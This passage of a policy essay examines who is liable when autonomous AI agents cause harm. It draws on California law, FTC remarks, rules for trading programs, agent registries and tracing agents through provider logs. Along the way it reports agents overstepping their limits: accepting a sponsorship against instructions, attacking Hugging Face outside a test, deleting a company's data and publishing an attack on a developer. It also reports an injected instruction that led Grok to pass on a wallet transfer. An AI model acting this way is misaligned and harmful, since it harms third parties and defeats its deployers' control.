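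AB 316 does not give victims a new claim. They still have to prove negligence, a defect or some other ground for liability. TechNet, an industry group, had warned that the bill would create strict liability by removing arguments about foreseeability. The Senate then added the clause that expressly keeps other defences. The Children's Advocacy Institute, one of the bill's sponsors, reports in its letter *Request for Signature* (2025) that the amendments ended the opposition. It compares the law to a dog-bite case in which a negligent owner can't blame the dog.

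The excluded and surviving arguments are hard to tell apart. A defendant may say that nobody could have foreseen what the model would do, which is close to saying that the model did it by itself. The California State Assembly analysis describes the bill as excluding a claim that the AI acted unforeseeably, yet also notes that evidence of foreseeability remains admissible, so it doesn't resolve the difficulty. The best reading is probably that a deployer can dispute whether this kind of harm was foreseeable, but cannot use the fact that software rather than a person took the final step as a defense.

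### An absent deployer who wins

Lena owns a café in Sacramento and uses a commercial agent to water her roof garden at night. She limits watering to ten minutes, tests the limit, and fits a separate leak sensor that rings her phone. One night, the developer installs a faulty update that removes the limit, and the agent leaves the water running. The sensor wakes her and she closes the valve within minutes, but water has already dripped through the ceiling onto two violins in Marco's workshop below. Marco sues her for negligence.

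Lena can't argue that the agent flooded the workshop of its own accord, but she doesn't need to. She can show that she took sensible precautions, that the limit worked until the developer removed it, and that she responded as soon as anyone could expect. If Marco argues that she should have taken another precaution, such as fitting a mechanical shut-off, he has to persuade the court that a reasonable person would have done so. If he can't, Lena owes him nothing, even though she was asleep and her agent did the damage.

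Marco can still sue the developer for a defective product because he lost property and not just money. In the EU, however, the directive would not cover the violins because he used them only for his trade.

Suppose instead that the court finds Lena 10% at fault for ignoring an earlier leak, and the developer 90%. The California State Assembly analysis suggests that a victim's compensation falls in proportion to other people's fault. But for financial losses, including the value of damaged property, California law would let Marco collect the full price of the violins from Lena. She would then have to recover the developer's share herself, and would bear that loss if the developer couldn't pay.

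### The FTC chairman's hammer

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American consumer protection law, has taken a similar position without a new statute. WCBM's *The FTC Chairman Issues a Warning to AI Companies About 'Rogue' AI* (2026) reports his remarks at a Reuters event in Austin on 25 September 2026, where he promised to resist "anthropomorphizing" AI agents and the idea that they "have wills and desires of their own". He said that where companies had announced that agents broke loose, the audit trails would show that "they were instructed to go do things and they did it". He compared an agent to a hammer and wanted the man who wielded it to suffer the consequences.

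Ferguson's factual claim is too broad because an agent, unlike a hammer, can take actions that nobody told it to take. Heyneman's agent accepted a sponsorship against its instructions. OpenAI told its agents to hack within a test, but nothing published shows that it told them to attack Hugging Face. PocketOS had given its agent safety rules, but *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the agent's access token allowed what the rules prohibited. Still, Ferguson's conclusion about responsibility doesn't depend on the factual claim, because people can also be responsible for the access they grant and the checks they omit.

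His remarks are not law, and his record suggests he favors limited developer liability. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a writing tool that could produce fake reviews. He thought a company should be liable for a tool with lawful uses only if it knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use it to break the law. The same day, he supported a case against DoNotPay for deceiving customers about what its AI could do. Under that approach, a company that falsely advertised an agent as safe to leave running overnight would face more legal risk than one that merely built an agent someone misused.

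Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that the FTC has opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, a group that evaluates AI models. The investigation reportedly covers safety controls and agents that operated outside their test environments. Ferguson sees no need for new laws until existing ones prove inadequate. In the same week, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate hearing that hacking laws are already poorly suited to agents.

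### Lessons from self-driving cars

British law covers self-driving cars whose users may not be watching the road. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim and can then claim against whoever was responsible, such as the manufacturer. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. It also requires a licensed operator to oversee journeys with nobody in charge.

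Interface proposes five levels of autonomy for AI agents on this model. At the lowest two, the user supervises closely and bears most of the liability. Responsibility starts to shift to developers and providers at the third and fourth levels, and falls mainly on them at the fifth, where the agent decides and acts with little human involvement. A developer could hand responsibility back to the user by asking them to intervene, if the user has enough time and warning.

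This suits a packaged assistant whose customer can change little more than its name. It fits OpenClaw poorly because the deployer can write the agent's rules, give it a bank password and tell it never to back down, while a passenger in a self-driving car does nothing comparable. A regulator also approves a self-driving car for a particular task and can compare it with human drivers, whereas a deployer can set an agent any task. Because deployers can often raise an agent's autonomy by switching off approvals, Interface's scale could reward them for supervising less, as Yao's contractor test would.

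Britain's 2018 Act lets an insurer limit or refuse payment to a policyholder who made forbidden changes to the car's software or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety. A person in charge who carelessly let the car drive itself when it was inappropriate gets nothing for their own injuries if that carelessness was the only cause of the accident. Similar exceptions for agents would leave the developer responsible for the system it supplied, and the deployer responsible for dangerous edits and for starting a job that should not have run unattended.

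## How financial markets assign responsibility for trading programs

Programs were buying and selling shares without human approval of each order long before AI agents existed, so financial regulators have had to decide who answers for them. Regulators mostly chose the firm that connects the program to the market. That firm must limit what the program can do and be able to stop it. If the firm lacks those controls, regulators can punish it without proving that anyone intended harm.

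### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a broker in New Jersey, accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012, one of its programs spent about 45 minutes buying and selling shares nobody had asked for, and Knight lost more than $460 million. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the settlement order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American stock markets, traces the fault back to 2003.

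The program split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. An old function called Power Peg had done this job before, using a counter that stopped it when the customer's order was filled. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and did not check whether Power Peg still worked. From then on, Power Peg would keep sending orders indefinitely if anything switched it on.

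In late July 2012 Knight installed new code to replace Power Peg. The new code reused the yes-or-no setting that had once activated Power Peg. A technician copied the code to seven of the eight servers and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. When trading began on 1 August, orders with that setting reached the eighth server and started Power Peg. Power Peg made 4 million trades in 154 stocks in response to 212 customer orders.

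Knight's staff had a chance to prevent this. From about 8.01 that morning, before the market opened at 9.30, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that cited the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

After the opening, senior staff saw a huge position building in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit did not block new orders, and the monitoring screen did not display it. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system, so its engineers tried to repair the program while it kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been installed correctly, which made those servers run Power Peg too.

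The Knight staff involved were all awake and reachable during the failure, so a deployer's presence is not a reliable safeguard. They needed an automatic limit and clear permission to shut the program down.

### A penalty without proof of intent

The SEC charged Knight with breaking the market access rule, which requires brokers to have controls "reasonably designed" to manage the risks of market access. This was the first case under the rule (SEC, 2013). The SEC did not have to show that an executive knew about the fault, and its order does not name the technician.

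The order says that Knight "willfully" broke the rule. A footnote defines this, in securities law, as meaning only that a person "knows what he is doing", even if they don't know they are breaking a rule. Prosecutors would have to prove much more to convict someone of hacking. Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings, so no court tested them. It paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls.

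Knight bore the trading loss, which pushed it to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013). Its trades also moved prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight made over half the trades, so some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones. The penalty went to the US Treasury and did not compensate the investors who got worse prices.

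### When no single program is the cause

In Knight's case, one program at one firm did the damage, but the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010 involved several interacting programs. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points within minutes and then recovered most of the loss. A joint inquiry by American regulators found that a fund company had set a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts at a pace based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs bought the contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised trading volume and made the first program sell faster.

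Each program was doing roughly what its owner had set it to do, in a market where traders were already nervous. The futures exchange's software then paused trading for five seconds, which let prices begin to recover before anyone had identified who was at fault.

Prosecutors later charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in west London, with spoofing, which is placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to mislead other traders. The law firm Perkins Coie wrote that his activity "allegedly contributed" to the crash. He pleaded guilty in November 2016 to one count of spoofing and one of wire fraud, according to the US Department of Justice's *United States v. Navinder Singh Sarao*. His plea established that he had acted dishonestly, but not who was responsible for the crash.

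### Limits before an order and a switch after it

Only an exchange's members can send it orders directly. Other investors go through a member, usually a broker, and may trade under the broker's identifier. The SEC therefore treats brokers as gatekeepers. The market access rule, which it adopted in the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), has five main requirements, set out in the Code of Federal Regulations' *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011):

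1. The broker sets a credit or capital limit for each customer and for itself, and its system rejects any order that would exceed the limit.
2. The system also rejects orders that look like mistakes because of their price, their size or because they duplicate others.
3. Only people and accounts that the broker has approved can use the system, and surveillance staff receive immediate reports of completed trades.
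4. The broker keeps "direct and exclusive control" of these checks. It can let a customer that is also a registered broker run some of the regulatory checks, but it remains responsible for them.
5. The broker reviews the controls at least once a year, and its chief executive certifies that they comply with the rule.

Working versions of the first two checks would have stopped Knight's program early. The certificate helped much less. In March 2012, Knight's chief executive signed one that mentioned "processes" for complying with the rule but did not certify that the controls complied, and he did not notice the difference. Having to sign gives a senior person a reason to ask questions, but the signature's value depends on how well the controls were reviewed.

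European rules deal more directly with stopping and identifying a program. Article 12 of *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires a trading firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel all its unexecuted orders immediately on every exchange it uses. The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm, and which trader, desk or client, is responsible for each order. Cancelling orders cannot undo completed trades, so it would have stopped Knight from buying more shares but left it holding the ones it had already bought. The firm keeps the information about each algorithm, and a regulator can ask for it, but an injured stranger can't simply look it up.

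Firms often use software that somebody else wrote. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), non-binding guidance from the EU's markets regulator, considers such a firm "fully and solely responsible" for complying with the trading rules. The firm must be able to suspend the algorithm without the supplier's consent. A firm that lets an unregulated client trade through its connection is also solely responsible for the client's compliance. Similarly, the *Market Access Rule* from FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate themselves, criticises brokers that rely on a vendor's controls without understanding how they work.

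ESMA also distinguishes hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, from soft blocks, which only warn. In May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London who meant to sell $58 million of shares created a $444 billion order by mistake and clicked past the warnings. Citigroup's systems blocked much of the order, but enough got through to cause a brief crash in Nordic markets. Requiring a person to approve an AI agent's requests has the same weakness as a soft block if that person approves them without reading them.

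The European trading rules apply when a program has chosen something about an order, such as its price or timing, whether or not a person approves each order. Unlike Yao's contractor test, they therefore do not reward a firm for supervising less.

The European rules do not mention AI, but ESMA expects firms to take it into account. It warns that many small adjustments can add up to a major untested change, and suggests testing again after retraining a model. It also wants firms to be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions, which is hard for a firm that uses a language model. Trading limits are easier to apply because they work even if nobody can explain the order. *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence*, a summary by the law firm Macfarlanes, adds that firms should consider how predictable the technology is when they set those limits.

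### Jitesh Thakkar and the reach of the law

American authorities have also tried to punish a programmer for what a trader did with his software. Jitesh Thakkar's company, Edge Financial Technologies, wrote a custom program for Sarao. One function, called Back-of-Book, kept Sarao's orders behind other people's in the queue, so they were unlikely to be filled. If anyone began to fill an order, the function immediately cancelled the rest of it.

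Edge did this work in 2013, so it played no part in the Flash Crash. Thakkar earned about $24,000, while Sarao made more than $13 million in illegal profits with the software, according to Bloomberg Law's *Spoofing Programmer Mistrial Sparks Questions About Future DOJ Prosecutions*, an article by two defence lawyers. Thakkar himself did not trade, but prosecutors charged him with conspiracy and with aiding and abetting Sarao's spoofing.

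The case went to trial in Chicago in 2019, and Sarao testified for the government. Thakkar's lawyers argued that the program had legitimate uses and compared him to a salesman whose phone ends up in a drug deal. The judge threw out the conspiracy charge for lack of evidence that the two men had agreed to spoof. He had also refused to give the jury an instruction on wilful blindness that would have given prosecutors another way to prove knowledge. The jury split ten to two in favour of acquittal on the remaining charges, and the government dropped the case on 23 April. Perkins Coie's *DOJ Abandons "Secondary" Spoofing Case* (2019) attributes the failure to the difficulty of proving an agreement or specific knowledge of wrongdoing.

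The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures markets, had more success with a civil case. In 2020 Edge accepted a court order finding that it had written the function knowing that Sarao planned to spoof. The order required Edge to pay $72,600, three times what it had earned, and barred it from programming for traders in those markets for two years, according to the CFTC's *Federal Court Orders Illinois Software Development Firm to Pay Penalty and Disgorgement* (2020). The CFTC dropped its claims against Thakkar personally and cannot bring them again. *CFTC agrees to dismiss Chicagoland software developer Jitesh Thakkar* (Rosen, 2020) notes that the order also let Edge sell its assets as it wound down, so the ban may have done it little harm.

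Thakkar's case was about as favourable to prosecutors as such a case is likely to be. He had one client for the program, built a function as that client wanted, and knew what it did. The developer of a general-purpose agent has many customers and usually knows nothing about a particular run. The CFTC can still pursue engineers who knowingly take part in a fraud. In April 2026 it settled a case that included aiding-and-abetting claims against Nishad Singh, the former head of engineering at the failed cryptocurrency exchange FTX (Baker Botts' *CFTC Settlement in Singh Matter Highlights Cooperation Credit and Aiding-and-Abetting Claims*). Singh was not a trader, but unlike an outside developer, he worked for the company that committed the fraud.

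Regulators can hold programmers responsible more easily through licensing than through prosecution. Since 2017 FINRA has required brokers' employees who are primarily responsible for designing or significantly changing a share-trading algorithm to pass an exam and register as securities traders. The requirement also covers the people who supervise this work day to day, but not every programmer who writes code to someone else's design. FINRA can then discipline a registered designer, or bar them from the industry, without a criminal trial. The requirement would not have covered Thakkar, an outside contractor for a futures trader. It would not cover most developers of AI agents either, because they do not work for brokers.

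### AI agents with their own money

Ordinary investors can now let AI agents trade for them. Robinhood, an American broker, introduced accounts for AI agents in July 2026, and at least 50,000 of its roughly 14 million active users took an interest within a month. Finance Magnates' *Getting to Know your (AI) Agent* reports that in recent public contests with real money, most models lost money and traded too much, and that models given the same instructions made very different decisions.

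The customer usually bears the losses a trading program causes. Every provider of agentic trading services agrees on this, according to Finder's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?* (2026). Lichtenberg (2026) writes in *What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* that if an agent misreads an instruction to exchange $10,000 and gambles it away, nobody currently has to pay the money back.

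The market access rule does not change this, because its credit limits protect the broker and the market. An agent can lose a customer's entire savings without exceeding those limits. Cryptocurrency services may offer even less protection. Binance's Agent OS, which lets AI agents trade on its exchange, launched in August 2026 without built-in loss limits. The OECD's *Binance Launches Agent OS Allowing AI Agents to Trade* (2026) notes that customers must set their own limits on subaccounts, and classes the launch as a hazard because it had not yet caused any known loss.

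The best-documented loss is still that of Lobstar Wilde, an agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet. It gave the money away after its owner had woken up, found it stuck and restarted it. An overlong tool name had crashed its previous session. According to pashpashpash, the new session had no record of what was in the wallet. Days earlier, a stranger had created a token in the agent's name and given the agent 5% of the supply. The agent bought about $300 worth of the token for someone begging on Twitter, mistook its whole balance of 52 million tokens for the new purchase, and sent them all.

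The size of the loss is less clear. The owner put it at $450,000, but Finance Magnates' *AI Crypto Bot “Accidentally” Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* valued the tokens at about $250,000 and reported that the recipient could sell them for only about $40,000. The owner bore the loss on paper, but he had put only $50,000 into the wallet. It soon held over $300,000 because the publicity generated more trading fees. Anyone who had bought the token may have lost money when the recipient sold, but nobody appears to have measured those losses.

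In May 2026 a wallet linked to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, lost tokens worth about $150,000, or about $200,000 according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1556*. Bankr, a service that makes cryptocurrency transactions in response to messages, had created the wallet automatically for Grok's account on X. An attacker disguised an instruction so that Grok passed it on, and Bankr's software carried out the transfer. The attacker has returned about 80% of the funds, and the rest is in dispute, according to BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet*.

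It is unclear who bore the loss of the money that is still missing. Bankr's founder said that nobody at xAI administered the wallet and that whoever controlled Grok's X account controlled the wallet. xAI runs that account but may never have asked for a wallet, while Bankr created the wallet and received the returned money. With a brokerage account, the account agreement would normally have established, before the first trade, who owned the money.

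In both cases an agent lost money. A different problem would arise if an agent manipulated a market to make money. Spoofing requires an intention to cancel orders when placing them, so if an agent discovered the tactic on its own while its deployer was asleep, prosecutors might find nobody with the necessary intent. The SEC could still ask whether the agent's broker had adequate controls. EU regulators could also act against orders that give misleading signals, because EU civil rules on manipulation depend more on the orders' effect than on the trader's intention.

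### How much of this would work for other agents

These rules depend on four things that most deployments of AI agents lack. Trading firms need a licence, so regulators know who they are and can exclude them. They must hold capital, so they can absorb some losses. They trade on exchanges that can pause everyone at once and, if their terms allow it, cancel mistaken trades, as Quoine tried to do. Firms and exchanges also keep detailed records, so the SEC could reconstruct Knight's 45 minutes. The deployer of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in a post, needed no licence or capital to put it online. No equivalent of an exchange could withdraw the post, and Shambaugh had to work out the agent's movements from its public GitHub activity.

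The gatekeeper's duty is the part most worth copying. Cloud services, payment companies and large platforms, like brokers, give agents access to things that can cause harm, and they know at least a customer's account or payment card. If Amazon had set a hard spending limit by default, it would have stopped the agent in the DN42 scan long before the bill reached $6,531. Such a duty might also lead companies to turn away customers they could not easily check. Brokers earn fees for taking on the risk of giving customers access, while a free website would have more reason to ban agents altogether.

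Hard limits work well for anything a computer can count, such as money spent, records deleted or messages sent. A limit of 100 deletions would have helped PocketOS if its hosting company had enforced it on individual records, though a single command that deletes a whole database has to be blocked separately. Limits are much less useful against harm that depends on content. MJ Rathbun published one blog post about Shambaugh, and Muse disclosed Matt Robb's address in one message, so no sensible limit on volume would have stopped either.

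Companies that run many agents could also assign responsibility for the whole system, as markets do. Romanchuk and Bondar suggest this as a remedy for overloaded reviewers. In Knight's case, the SEC examined whether the firm's controls were adequate, rather than who had approved each of its 4 million trades. A regulator could do the same for a company whose agents change its software overnight, and the chief executive could certify the controls. Requiring annual reviews and certificates from a hobbyist with one agent would be absurd, so the duty there would have to fall on the companies that supply the agent's model, hosting or payments.

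An agent with its own cryptocurrency wallet can trade on some exchanges that have no broker and do not check identities. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, imagine an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and causes harm years after its owner has died. Market rules do not establish who is responsible in that case, because they hold a licensed firm responsible and such an agent would not need one.

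## Identifiers, registries and the tracing of unlabelled agents

A trading firm needs a licence, but the deployer of an agent that posts on a forum or emails a stranger usually needs only an account, which may be in an invented name. Deployers could label their agents in advance, with a record linking each label to a real person. Investigators may still be able to trace an unlabelled agent through the company that hosts its model.

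### Identifiers, binding and certificates

Chan and colleagues divide labelling into three parts: identifiers, identity binding and certification. An identifier distinguishes one running copy of an agent from the others. Chan and colleagues compare identifiers to the numbers that an operating system gives to running programs. Thousands of people may run the same software on the same model, each with different tools, memory and instructions, so the software's name does not show whose agent sent a message.

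Identity binding means verifying the legal identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. An official register similarly links a car's number plate to its keeper, although a bystander cannot identify anyone from the plate alone. An agent could be linked to several parties, such as the employee who uses it, the company that employs them and an insurer that has accepted some of the risk. The link does not settle who is liable, just as the keeper of a car may not have been driving it.

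A certifier vouches for a claim about an agent, such as which tools it can use or how much it may do without approval, and can withdraw the certificate later. Certificates suit limits that software enforces from outside the model, such as a spending cap. A certificate that describes an agent's character could soon be out of date if the agent can rewrite its own instructions, as MJ Rathbun could.

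MJ Rathbun's GitHub account already served as an identifier of sorts. It let Scott Shambaugh follow the agent's activity for 59 hours, but nothing public connected the account to a person.

### From a message to a name

Suppose that Priya runs an agent that answers questions on a beekeeping forum. One night, while she is asleep, it falsely accuses Tom, a honey seller, of diluting his honey with syrup. The forum accepts only labelled agents, and an identity service has checked Priya's passport. Tom could get from the comment to Priya in five steps:

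1. The agent sends its comment with its identifier and a digital signature, which it makes with a secret key. The forum can see the identifier but not Priya's name.
2. The forum looks up the matching public key in a registry, uses it to check the signature, and confirms that nobody has cancelled the identifier. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a national registry that would store owners and public keys, expects this check to take milliseconds. The forum now knows that the sender holds the right key and that somebody has verified the deployer.
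3. Tom complains to the forum. It can delete the comment and block the agent without finding out who Priya is.
4. The forum forwards the complaint to the identity service, which knows Priya's name and can contact her. Tom still does not know it.
5. Tom asks a court to order the identity service to disclose the name. If the judge agrees, he can sue her.

AI Frontiers, an online publication, describes a flexible version of this system. Depending on the risk, the other party to a transaction could ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that the agent has a pseudonymous identifier, or ask for particular details. A neutral third party would hold the sensitive information and release it through legal process if the agent caused harm.

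The last step can fail even if the records are perfect, because American courts protect anonymous speech. In *Dendrite v. Doe* (2001), a New Jersey appeals court held that a company seeking the name of an anonymous critic must try to notify the critic, identify the offending statements and produce enough evidence to support its claim. The judge then weighs the strength of the claim against the critic's right to remain anonymous. Tom could probably meet that test by having his honey analysed. Shambaugh might not, since he does not consider MJ Rathbun's post libellous. A register would have let GitHub reach the deployer quickly, but Shambaugh might never have learned who the deployer was.

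### Three designs for a register

Werbach (2026), in *Agents, Inc*, proposes three tiers of registration, modelled partly on company law. Basic registration gives an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration also records defined attributes and gives the agent a recognised place in law, with legal protections to encourage voluntary registration. Full registration requires a bond and an agreed method of resolving disputes. Werbach offers limited liability as an incentive, which courts could withdraw from people who abuse it. He expects the registry to give insurers the information they need, so the system could sustain itself without government mandates.

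Limiting liability for deployers who identify themselves would help some victims and hurt others. A victim who could not otherwise trace an agent would gladly accept a smaller claim in return for learning who deployed it. But if the agent belonged to a well-known bank, the victim could find the bank anyway, and the limit would only reduce the claim.

Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026), in *Law at the Speed of AI*, propose registering each agent as a legal object tied to one or more identified people or companies. Digital legal instruments attached to the agent would set out its authority, and software would check the agent's actions against them as it worked. They argue that current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and has permission to use a resource, but cannot establish who is legally responsible for it or whether anyone validly granted its authority.

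This design could have prevented the Davos sponsorship. If Sebastian Heyneman's agent had carried an instrument that capped its commitments at 1,000 francs, the software could have blocked the deal. If the businessman could also have looked up the cap, he could not reasonably have believed that the agent could agree to 24,000. Software can easily check a sum of money, but an instruction not to harass anyone would be much harder to check.

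The third design has no central registrar. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) builds on decentralised identifiers, which anyone can create from a cryptographic key. Other parties can then issue signed credentials about the holder, such as one confirming that a verified person deployed the agent. Ramil and colleagues think central registration suits agents badly, because agents are copied and retired at machine speed across platforms that don't trust one another. They would add a fingerprint of the model, a record of the agent's behaviour and a time-limited authorisation from a human.

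Without such a credential, a decentralised identifier shows only that two messages came from holders of the same key. Ramil and colleagues assume that an attacker can register valid identifiers at negligible cost. ERC-8004, a standard for recording agents on blockchains (public ledgers that many computers maintain jointly), lets anyone register an agent. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (2026), each registration is a transferable token. An agent's current owner may therefore not be the person who was running it when it caused harm.

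The standard also lets customers leave feedback about agents, which might help people choose a trustworthy one. But *Web3 x AI Agents* (2025) reports that only 21,872 addresses had left feedback, 7% of the number that had registered agents. On one blockchain, 108 addresses wrote 29,626 entries, and on another a single address wrote every entry. The study concludes that these registries certify "that a record exists rather than that it means anything". A government registry that accepted names without checking them would have the same weakness, so verifying the deployer matters more than choosing between a central and a decentralised register.

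### One bill, some guidance and few duties

The most relevant American proposal is the AI AGENT Act, from Senator Mark Warner of Virginia. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that the bill would give people the right to have an agent use large online platforms on their behalf. Companies that provide such agents would first have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove them for breaking the rules. The bill does not specify who bears the loss when an agent acts without authorisation.

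Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it was then pending before the Senate Commerce Committee. It imposes no duty on anyone for now, and it will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The *AI AGENT Act of 2026*, a discussion draft that Warner (2026) published in June, gives more detail about who would register. It covers platforms with more than 50 million customers or subscribers in the United States. Someone who runs an agent only for themselves counts as a provider, so even a hobbyist would have to register before using a platform's interface for agents. The FTC could let providers register by vouching for themselves, and platforms could turn away agents whose providers had not registered. Agents would also have to keep real-time records of their actions. The draft gives the user access to those records but gives none to people the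 agent harms, and it makes an exception for records that the user has told the agent to delete.

The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on voluntary technical guidance. In its February concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), NIST asks what information an agent's identity should contain, whether the identity should last for one task or longer, and how to issue and cancel keys. The paper concentrates on agents inside organisations, where an employer already knows its staff. In *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, Galluzzo (2026) reports more than 600 formal responses and a planned project to demonstrate the technology. By mid-November, NIST had published a summary of the responses and was still inviting comments to help it draft a project description, according to its *Software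 and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

Neither the United States nor the EU has a general law in force that requires people to register an ordinary agent. The EU's AI Act provides for a public database of certain high-risk systems, but its high-risk rules are not yet in force. The database will list systems rather than each running copy. Since 2022, China has required some providers of algorithmic services to file details of each service with its internet regulator. Under a California law from 2019, people who use bots to send some sales and election messages must disclose that the sender is a bot, but they do not have to name its owner.

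### Whether a register would have identified MJ Rathbun's deployer

MJ Rathbun's deployer used pseudonymous accounts and models from several companies, and had no duty to register. Werbach's voluntary scheme, which offers legal protection in exchange for traceable registration, would have given them little reason to do so, because they were running a hobby experiment and wanted to stay anonymous.

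The AI AGENT Act would probably not have covered them either. It applies to consumer-facing platforms, and it is unclear whether GitHub, a site for programmers, would qualify. The registration duty also applies to a special interface for agents, but MJ Rathbun used an ordinary account. Davis Wright Tremaine points out that the bill does not address an agent that controls a browser and appears to a platform as its user.

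Blycha and colleagues argue that organisations should admit only registered agents. If GitHub had enforced such a rule, MJ Rathbun's deployer would have had to identify themselves or keep the agent off the site. But GitHub would have needed a way to recognise an unregistered agent posing as a person. Matplotlib's existing ban on autonomous agents had not kept MJ Rathbun out.

With a decentralised identifier, the deployer could have created a valid label in seconds and remained anonymous. The agent's signature would have linked the attack and the later apology to the same key, but the shared account already suggested that they had a common source. The model fingerprint that Ramil and colleagues propose would have changed whenever the deployer switched models.

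Only an identity check on every GitHub account, whether a person or an agent used it, would reliably have produced the deployer's name. If only agents' accounts were checked, a deployer who wanted to avoid the rules for agents could open an account as a human.

### What labelling costs

Checking everyone's identity would end anonymous participation for millions of people who have done nothing wrong, including whistleblowers and those hiding from a violent partner. Chan and colleagues suggest revealing only limited information in ordinary dealings, such as the fact that a real person is responsible for the agent. That protects people from other users, but somebody still holds the names, and a thief or a government could obtain them. Keeping the register of identifiers separate from the list of names would help, because a break-in at one would not expose both.

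Identifiers can also be stolen. A valid signature proves only that the signer had the key, and an agent that holds its own key might give it to a stranger, as some agents in *Agents of Chaos* gave away other things. The innocent deployer would then be the first suspect, and if they were asleep they might not cancel the key for hours. A court should therefore treat an identifier as a lead and look for other evidence before holding its owner liable. NIST observes that many identity problems with agents have troubled identity systems for decades.

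The cost of registration depends on what people have to register. A follow-up investigation by METR, summarised by Davis Wright Tremaine, attributed the Hugging Face intrusion to about 700 agents, far too many to register by hand. It would be cheaper to verify a deployer once and let their software issue an identifier to each agent it starts, including sub-agents. The expense would be negligible for a bank but might matter to a student with one agent. Legislators could limit the duty to agents that spend money or contact strangers, and exempt those that only organise their owner's files.

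Labels can work for self-hosted models, meaning those that deployers run on their own computers, because a platform can require a signature from such an agent as easily as from any other. If the platform doesn't require one, an investigator has to rely on network addresses, hosting companies and payments, because no model provider has an account for the deployer.

### Tracing an agent by what it reads

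When a model provider is involved, no single party has all the evidence. A victim can see what an agent did but not which account paid for its model. The provider has the account records but doesn't know that one of its millions of sessions has harmed someone. *Who Owns This Agent?* (Chocron, Gressel and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to connect what the victim saw to the provider's account records.

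An authorised body, such as the police or a platform's abuse team, can trace an unlabelled agent by putting a distinctive marker in something the agent is about to read. In a message to a customer-support agent, the marker could be an invented reference code such as RMA-7T4Q19. The agent's software passes the message to the model, so the code appears in the model provider's log. The authorised body notes when it sent the message and asks each provider to search its logs for the code within a narrow period around that time. A provider that finds the code can identify the account, then warn the deployer, suspend the account or respond to a legal demand for the deployer's name.

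This is easiest when the agent accepts messages. Otherwise, the investigator has to guess where the agent will go next and leave the marker there. MJ Rathbun regularly checked GitHub for replies, so a comment on one of its proposals would probably have been enough.

When deployers did nothing to avoid being traced, the searches recovered every reference code that Chocron and colleagues placed in conversations and every random code in web servers' responses to an agent doing hacking exercises. Real agents may lose a code before it reaches the model, because some software condenses web pages first. When a language model did the condensing, the visible codes reported in the paper still got through more than 60% of the time.

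Some software rewrites what an agent receives, for example by transcribing a phone call, so Chocron and colleagues also tested markers based on style or meaning. They chose five of 30 writing patterns at random and worked them into the human side of a conversation. A detector counted a match if it found at least three of the five. It recovered 96.4% of the marked conversations and wrongly matched 1.5% of the unmarked ones. For web pages, it recovered 96.9% but wrongly matched 10.6%. Deliberate evasion lowers the recovery rate.

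A small language model generated the conversations, each only twelve turns long. Real users write in more varied ways and may have much longer sessions, so a provider would have to remeasure the error rates on its own traffic.

### The base rate

Even a false-match rate of 1.5% produces many false matches when a provider searches many sessions. If 10,000 sessions are active during the search period, about 150 unrelated ones will match (10,000 × 0.015). At most one session belongs to the agent that caused the harm, and the search has a 96.4% chance of matching it if it is there. A match picked at random therefore has a less than 1% chance of being the right one.

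Such a list can't justify suspending an account, let alone naming its owner in a lawsuit. But it reduces 10,000 sessions to about 150, which staff could examine by hand, although they would be reading the conversations of about 150 people who had nothing to do with the incident. A busy provider might have far more than 10,000 sessions, and investigators who don't know which provider to ask must search several.

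A stricter test produces fewer false matches but misses more agents. When the detector had to find six of nine patterns, the false-match rate in the experiments fell to 0.2%, or about 20 in 10,000 sessions, but it recovered only 79% of the marked conversations. Investigators could instead repeat the original test with a new set of patterns. If the errors in each round were independent, two rounds would leave about two false matches in 10,000 sessions and still catch 93% of the marked conversations. The errors probably are not independent, because a long conversation in varied styles could match falsely both times.

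A random reference code is very unlikely to appear in an unrelated session, so an investigator should try a code first and use the patterns only if the code fails.

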